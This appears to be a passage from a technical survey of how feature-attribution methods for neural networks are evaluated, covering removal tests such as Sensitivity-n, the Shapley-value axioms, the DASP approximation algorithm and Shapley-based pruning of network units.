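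One reply is to retrain the network on the altered images, as Sara Hooker and colleagues did in a 2018 test called ROAR. Several attribution methods performed about the same as random rankings, according to the summary in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans. Gevaert and colleagues reject retraining because a retrained network can rely on other parts of the image and can learn from the shape of the masked area. ROAR therefore measures which pixels are informative in the data, which is of limited help in explaining a network already in use. A later test, ROAD, fills the gaps with values closer to those of real images.

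It is less clear how much the replacement value matters. Richard Tomsett and colleagues found in 2020 that it strongly influenced the scores. Gevaert and colleagues compared constant, blurred and random replacements on ImageNet and found correlations of 0.54 to 0.92 between versions of the same test. Correlations between different tests were generally much lower, so the choice of test seems to matter more than the replacement value.

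Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, avoid removal by placing four images in a grid and wiring the network so that only one of them can affect a given output. Any attribution to the other three must be wrong. When they compared all the methods at the same layer of the network, some apparent differences between methods disappeared. The test detects attribution to images that cannot affect the output, but it does not show whether a method has divided the credit correctly within the image that can.

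Another weakness is the random choice of pixels. Ancona and colleagues drew features uniformly because they assumed no prior knowledge of how features are related, which lets the test work on text as well as images. But in a photograph, a missing pixel can largely be inferred from its neighbours. The number of possible sets also grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so 100 draws cover a smaller share of them in larger images. Gevaert and colleagues responded by dividing each image into segments and removing random groups of segments. They computed both versions 100 times on each of 256 images, and theirs had a much better signal-to-noise ratio on large images. Their version averages the attributions in each segment, where Sensitivity-n would sum them, so it is steadier but tests a slightly different property.

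Even a perfect sensitivity-n score would not show that an explanation helps anyone. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) lists usefulness to humans as a separate measure from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes a similar point about basic checks, such as whether an attribution changes when the network's weights are randomised. A method can pass these checks and still be uninformative for the task. People usually defend such tests by arguing that user studies have problems too. Gevaert and colleagues call user studies hard to set up and subjective, and note that people can find an explanation sensible even when it misrepresents the model. Sensitivity-n was meant to catch that error, so it complements user studies but cannot replace them.

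### Later benchmarks

Sensitivity-n is still used, though often in altered form. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) uses the same correlation with a single fixed set size, a version now usually called faithfulness correlation, and notes that random sampling may estimate it inaccurately. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) calls essentially the same measure "fidelity" and describes it as popular. Infidelity, a related measure, replaces the correlation with a squared error, so it detects a constant added to every attribution, which the correlation misses.

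Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, use Sensitivity-n on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. With a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, the average correlation was about 0.02 for Integrated Gradients and indistinguishable from zero for the plain gradient. Their own method, Reveal-IG, scored highest of the eight tested, at 0.08. Results were similar for a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network. A correlation of 0.08 corresponds to less than 1% of the variation in the output, so even Reveal-IG predicted very little. They do not report which $n$ they used, so it is hard to tell how much of this is due to the methods and how much to removing scattered pixels.

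Their results also show how much a method's standing depends on the test. Blur-IG, a variant of Integrated Gradients that starts from a blurred image, came first on the ResNet when they ranked pixels by the absolute value of the attributions, but it scored 0.003 on Sensitivity-n.

In a larger benchmark, *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran 13 attribution methods on eight image networks and found that faithfulness correlation separated the methods poorly. They removed 224 features at a time, less than half a per cent of the image, and drew 20 random sets per image instead of their software's default of 100. They also took the absolute value of every attribution beforehand, which treats evidence against a class as evidence for it. Any of these choices could have obscured real differences between methods, and the researchers limit the finding to this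 configuration.

Their other results suggest that rankings of methods don't generalize well. When they ranked methods by whether the highest-scoring pixel fell on the object, the rankings on different networks had an average correlation of only 0.35. Gevaert and colleagues had found that rankings also varied across datasets. DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT over several baselines, beat plain DeepLIFT on most ImageNet images but lost on most MNIST images, even though it requires more computation. They advise developers to run a benchmark on their own data before choosing a method.

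Many recent papers on images instead use deletion and insertion curves, which track the output as pixels are removed or restored in order of importance. *Learn to Rank* (2026) uses them to compare methods on vision transformers. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises attributions for the area between the two curves, so a high score on that measure is not independent evidence of a good explanation. The paper also reports other measures and tries different ways of replacing pixels.

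Removal tests are also used on language models, where they have the same difficulties. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that the usual tests may penalise some methods unfairly, because the amount of information removed depends on how a method spreads its scores, and it corrects for the expected loss of information. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) examines the problem of signs for features inside a language model. Attributions computed separately for each input better predicted the direction of a feature's effect, but their advantage in predicting its importance disappeared once the analysis accounted for which features were active.

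Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that such disagreements are to be expected. They prove that common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and conclude that the choice of test should depend on what the explanation is for. In their example, an American lender that turns down a credit applicant must state its principal reasons, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed picking the factors with the largest Shapley values. Shanklin and colleagues show that this selects the reasons that score highest on a variant of faithfulness correlation. But the law is also meant to help applicants learn where they fell short so that they can improve, and a high correlation does not guarantee that.

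## Shapley values for explaining and for shrinking networks

In 2019, Ancona chose the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley had introduced in 1953. He chose it for its provable properties, rather than relying on tests that can give conflicting results.

### The Shapley value and the claim that it is unique

Suppose all features start at their baseline values and switch to their actual values one at a time, in random order. Each switch may change the output. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders:

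$$R_i = \sum_{T \subseteq P \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(N-|T|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\big]$$

Here $P$ is the set of all $N$ features, and $v(T)$ is the output when only the features in $T$ have their actual values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $T$ come before feature $i$.

In the earlier counterexample $h$ at (2, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1 only when both features are on. Whichever feature is turned on second gets the credit, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

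Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm*, based their case for Shapley values on six axioms:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the full change from the baseline.
- Null player: a feature that never affects the output gets zero.
- Symmetry: two features that the function treats interchangeably get the same attribution if their values and baselines are the same.
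- Linearity: if a network's output is a weighted sum of two smaller networks' outputs, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Continuity: nearly identical inputs get nearly identical attributions.
- Implementation invariance: networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.

Shapley values satisfy all six. Proposition 2 of the paper, that no other method satisfies the first five, is false as stated. If it were true, it would be a strong argument for using Shapley values.

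Integrated Gradients violates continuity for some networks. With a zero baseline, it credits all of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ to the smaller input, so the credit jumps from $x_1$ to $x_2$ between the nearby points (1, 1.01) and (1.01, 1). Each input's Shapley value is half the minimum, which is 0.5 at both points.

The problem arises because the gradient of the minimum jumps where the inputs are equal. In a network with only smooth nonlinearities, such as the sigmoid, the gradient has no jumps and Integrated Gradients satisfies all five axioms, but it still differs from the Shapley value. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at (5, 1), Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) calculate attributions to $x_1$ and $x_2$ of 180 and 36 with Integrated Gradients, and 170 and 46 with Shapley values, in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*.

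The proposition is still false when limited to ReLU networks. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a family of methods that split each feature's change into equal steps and average over random orders of all the steps. One step per feature gives the Shapley value, and on smooth functions the result approaches Integrated Gradients as the steps get finer. With two steps per feature, the method satisfies all five axioms on every continuous function, because it only adds and subtracts outputs at a fixed set of points between the baseline and the input. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (2, 1), it gives 1/3 and 2/3, whereas the Shapley values are 1/2 each.

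Under the classical uniqueness theorem, as stated in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024), only the Shapley value satisfies completeness, linearity and the equivalents of null player and symmetry for any finite set of players. The theorem assumes that each player is either in the game or out of it. A pixel can also take values in between, so the theorem does not rule out other methods.

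Further axioms can close the gap. Ancona and colleagues describe their proposition as a direct consequence of Sun and Sundararajan's *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011). But the general theorem quoted in that paper also requires scale invariance and monotonicity. Scale invariance means that changing a feature's units doesn't affect the attributions. Monotonicity means that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising the feature cannot lower its attribution. Sun and Sundararajan's own uniqueness result covers only a narrow class of functions, on which the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients give the same attributions.

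Integrated Gradients also has uniqueness theorems. Some early ones had counterexamples, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, prove that it is the only method satisfying each of four other sets of axioms. The choice between Shapley values and Integrated Gradients therefore depends on which axioms one cares about. Ancona and his colleagues seem to have noticed this problem, because a footnote in their 2020 pruning paper limits the uniqueness claim for Shapley values to a setting where each unit is either on or off, and names continuous methods that otherwise share the same properties.

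### Objections to Shapley-based explanation

Accepting the axioms still leaves open how to represent an absent feature. Ancona used a fixed baseline. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) describes three common alternatives, which draw the missing values at random, from data that match the features still present, or from a causal model of the data. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that, without a baseline, attributions cannot both sum to the model's output and give zero to features the model ignores. For example, a model that always outputs 5 ignores all its features, so their attributions should all be zero, but they would have to total 5.

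Matching the missing values to the features still present can credit a feature that the model ignores. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, a model outputs $y^2$ and never uses $x$. In the data, $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 1 or 2, except in one rare case where both are 5. Knowing that either value is 5 identifies the rare case, so $x$ gets half the credit for that case's high output. A linear model of diabetes progression ignored seven of its ten features, but the conditional method gave all seven non-zero attributions, while Shapley values with a fixed baseline gave them zero. Someone using the conditional method to check a model for discrimination could wrongly conclude that it used a protected characteristic.

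*An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) answers that drawing the missing values without conditioning on the others removes the problem. Most software already does this for convenience, according to *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), although the original definition of SHAP was conditional. The drawback is that the model has to process unrealistic inputs, as in removal tests such as Sensitivity-n. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes this trade-off and notes that conditional versions require heavy computation and can give every feature the same attribution.

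Ancona's fixed baseline gives no credit to unused features, but it does nothing to prevent unrealistic inputs. With a black baseline, Shapley values require pictures in which some pixels are black and the rest unchanged, whereas Integrated Gradients only dims the picture. A fixed baseline does let the user ask a precise question. For example, to explain a refused loan, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on everything they can't change, such as age, so that only the other features receive credit.

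The explanation also depends on the form of the output. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) compared Shapley values for a model's probability, its log-odds and its final yes-or-no decision. The three sets of values could disagree on which feature mattered most and even on whether a feature counted for or against. Kumar and Chandran conclude that a model has no unique Shapley explanation. Different answers are arguably to be expected, since these are three different functions, but a bank that reports the main reasons for a decision should then say which function it explained.

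According to *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, linearity causes another weakness, which is that very different games can have the same Shapley values. The two features of $h$, for example, would still have Shapley values of 0.5 if each were worth 0.5 on its own and they didn't interact. The paper proposes nonlinear methods that keep the other necessary axioms. These may give better summaries, but they can't remove the problem entirely, because any attribution reduces the 1,023 independent values of a ten-player game to ten numbers.

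### How DASP works

Computing exact Shapley values requires the network's output for every subset of the features. For 18 features that is 2<sup>18</sup>, or 262,144, evaluations, and each further feature doubles the number. Sampling random orders of the features takes fewer evaluations and gives unbiased estimates, but with many features it still takes thousands. DASP replaces the sampling with a calculation of averages.

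In a random order, a feature is equally likely to arrive at any position. Its Shapley value is therefore a plain average over the number $k$ of features that come before it:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{|T|=k}\big[v(T\cup\{i\})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{|T|=k}\big[v(T)\big]\Big)$$

Here $T$ is a random set of $k$ other features. DASP estimates both averages without drawing any sets. It starts with the first layer, where neuron $j$ adds up products $x_i w_{ij}$ of inputs and weights. If a random $k$ of the $N$ features are present and the rest are zero, this sum is approximately Gaussian (bell-shaped), with

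$$\text{mean} = k\mu_j, \qquad \text{variance} = k\sigma_j^2\,\frac{N-k}{N-1}$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j^2$ are the mean and variance of the $N$ products. The variance falls to zero when all the features are present, because there is only one way to choose them all. (The published pseudocode keeps the same factor after setting aside the feature under study, when only $N-1$ remain, so it leaves a little variance even when all of those are present.)

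DASP then passes the mean and variance through the network, using formulas that Jochen Gast and Stefan Roth published in 2018 for tracking uncertainty. In a linear layer, the weights multiply the means and the squared weights multiply the variances. For a ReLU, the formulas give the exact mean and variance of a Gaussian whose negative values are set to zero, and DASP treats the result as a new Gaussian. DASP needs the variance because a ReLU's average output depends on how spread out its inputs are. If the input averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the output averages about 0.4, not 0.

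To include feature $i$, DASP adds $x_i w_{ij}$ to the mean of each first-layer sum and runs the network again. It then subtracts the mean output without the feature from the mean output with it to get the feature's contribution for that $k$, and averages these contributions over $k$ to get the attribution.

With 18 features there are 324 pairs of feature and coalition size. Each pair needs two passes, and a pass that tracks variances takes about twice as much computation as a normal one. The total equals roughly 1,300 normal evaluations, about 200 times fewer than the exact calculation needs. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features, so a digit image with 784 pixels would still have over 600,000 pairs. DASP can reduce this number by trying only a few evenly spaced values of $k$.

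### Three experiments with DASP

Ancona and colleagues compared DASP with sampling, Integrated Gradients, two versions of DeepLIFT, Occlusion-1 and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted regression to the outputs for many feature sets. They measured each method's average error and how closely its ranking of features matched the ranking by true Shapley values.

The first network predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease, on a scale from 0 to 176, from a patient's age, sex and 16 voice measurements. Because there were only 18 features, Ancona and his coauthors could compute exact Shapley values for 100 test cases. DASP was more accurate than all the methods that don't converge to Shapley values, even when it tried only a few coalition sizes. Sampling eventually became more accurate than DASP, but needed far more evaluations of the network.

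The second task was to detect short patterns such as GATAA in DNA sequences of 200 letters, using a small convolutional network. Computing exact Shapley values was infeasible, so the reference values came from about 800,000 rounds of sampling for each of 50 sequences. DeepLIFT did best among the backpropagation methods when its two rules were combined as its inventors recommend, but DASP was more accurate. KernelSHAP needed many more evaluations to match DASP's ranking.

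The next test used MNIST digits and LeNet-5, a classic convolutional network. Computing the reference values for 50 images took 6 million evaluations and about four hours. DASP again beat the faster approximations, and both sampling and KernelSHAP needed many more evaluations to match it. KernelSHAP did worse than simple sampling. Ancona and colleagues speculate that its assumption of linearity explains this, but that seems doubtful, since they also note that the unregularised version they used converges to the exact values.

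These experiments measure closeness to Shapley values, which Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule aren't designed to compute. The results support DASP as an estimator, but they don't show that its explanations are better.

DASP also has no guarantee of accuracy. A sampling estimate gets closer to the true Shapley values with more samples, whereas DASP keeps an error even when it evaluates every coalition size. One source of error is that it treats the units in a layer as independent. Suppose two units always have the same activation and the next layer applies a ReLU to their difference. The true output is always zero, but DASP treats the difference as varying, so it calculates a positive average output and can attribute it to features. This would violate the null player axiom, one of the reasons for choosing Shapley values.

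By 2026, DASP was a specialised option among many Shapley methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP (for decision trees), DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP among the variants. DeepSHAP is the closest to DASP because it also works through a neural network layer by layer, but it passes attributions backwards, so they depend on how the network is built. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with a product of three features, all equal to 1. If the network multiplies the first two and then multiplies the result by the third, DeepSHAP gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, although the Shapley values are 1/3 each. DASP avoids this particular error by comparing outputs of the whole network. Its accuracy relative to newer estimators is harder to judge, because the comparisons in the DASP paper date from 2019 and use small networks.

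### Pruning a network of four units

The same calculation can score the parts of a network for structured pruning, the removal of whole neurons or filters. *Analysing Neural Network Topologies* (2019) used Shapley values to choose which neurons to remove and reported that they outperformed other heuristics. A year later, Ancona and colleagues examined why the usual metrics fail and when the choice of metric matters.

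Shapley values are better suited to pruning than to explanation. An engineer either keeps a unit or removes it, so the classical uniqueness theorem applies, and zero is the natural baseline because a removed unit contributes nothing. In pruning, the players are the units of one layer, and a unit's Shapley value is the average increase in the network's loss, or error, when that unit is removed from a random group of them.

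Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a network of four ReLU units that returns the larger of two numbers between 0 and 10:

$$\max(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + 0$$

The final zero is for unit D, whose output the network ignores. The loss is the mean squared error, which is 0 for the full network and 50 with all the units removed.

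| Unit | Contribution to the output | Shapley value | Loss after removing only this unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ½ ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | 6.25 | 2.08 |
| B | ½ ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 6.25 | 2.08 |
| C | ½ ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 37.5 | 29.17 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a squared error, each Shapley value is the average of the unit's contribution multiplied by the correct answer, so the four values are easy to check. They add up to the full loss of 50. They also meet the four conditions that Ancona and colleagues set for a good metric: D should get zero, A and B should get equal scores, A, B and C should get more than zero, and C should rank above A and B.

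Each of the four rival metrics fails at least one condition:

- The size of a unit's weights doesn't reveal that the network ignores D. It also gives A and B different scores, because the network spreads their weights differently before and after the ReLU.
- APoZ, which counts how often a unit outputs zero, also misses that D is useless, since it doesn't look at what happens after the unit.
- Sensitivity (the average size of the loss gradient) and the Taylor metric (the gradient times the activation) do take later layers into account. But this network makes no errors, so the gradient of its squared error is zero everywhere, and both metrics score A, B and C as worthless.

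The example is good evidence against these four metrics but weaker evidence for Shapley values. Removing one unit at a time, as in the last column of the table, also meets all four conditions and takes much less computation. It works less well when units can stand in for each other, because each then looks dispensable on its own.

### Pruning with little data

Unlike the scores from the four rival methods, Shapley values can be negative, so they can identify units that make the network worse. To test this, Ancona and colleagues took untrained networks with random weights and two hidden layers of 2,048 units. They computed Shapley values from 10,000 training images and deleted every unit whose average was negative, leaving the remaining weights unchanged. Accuracy rose from around 10%, the level of guessing, to 50.01% on MNIST and 23.25% on CIFAR-10 in the best of five random starts. Choosing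 units with labelled images is itself a form of learning, but the results show that the negative scores carry information.

Averaging each unit's score across images worked less well in trained networks. Some units helped greatly on some images and did harm on others, so their average could be low even though many images depended on them. Ancona and colleagues therefore ranked units by the mean plus twice the standard deviation across images. This protects such units, but the scores no longer add up to the loss gap. The later results therefore come from a modified Shapley ranking, and the axioms don't fully explain its success.

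They used this ranking to remove the units of each layer one by one, without retraining, and recorded how much the loss rose on average. Lower numbers are better:

| Ranking | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 (photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Size of weights | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Taylor | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Random | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| APoZ | 0.30 | 0.56 |

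On CIFAR-10, three of the rivals were barely better than random and APoZ was worse.

In the main experiment, they pruned several layers in turn, scoring the units with only 100 images and doing no further training. They used two versions of VGG16, a standard convolutional network, one trained to classify CIFAR-10 photographs and the other to classify 200 species of birds. They removed 25% or 50% of the units in each pruned layer of the first, and 20% or 40% in the second. Shapley values preserved accuracy best in all four cases. Random pruning came second on CIFAR-10 at the 25% level but did poorly on the birds, where Taylor was second.

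These results apply when there is too little data to repair the network after pruning. Deepak Mittal and colleagues had found that, with enough further training, networks recover equally well whichever metric is used, even if units are removed at random. Ancona and colleagues also saw the gaps between metrics shrink as they added data in their own experiments. Their case for Shapley values is therefore strongest when the original training data is private, or when someone adapts a large network to a small dataset.

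Ancona released the code as TorchPruner, a package for PyTorch. It estimates Shapley values by sampling, and the paper suggests DASP might speed this up. With five samples and 100 images, scoring one layer of the CIFAR-10 network took between 4 and 22 seconds on a single graphics card. This was much longer than the other metrics took, but negligible compared with the time needed to train the network.
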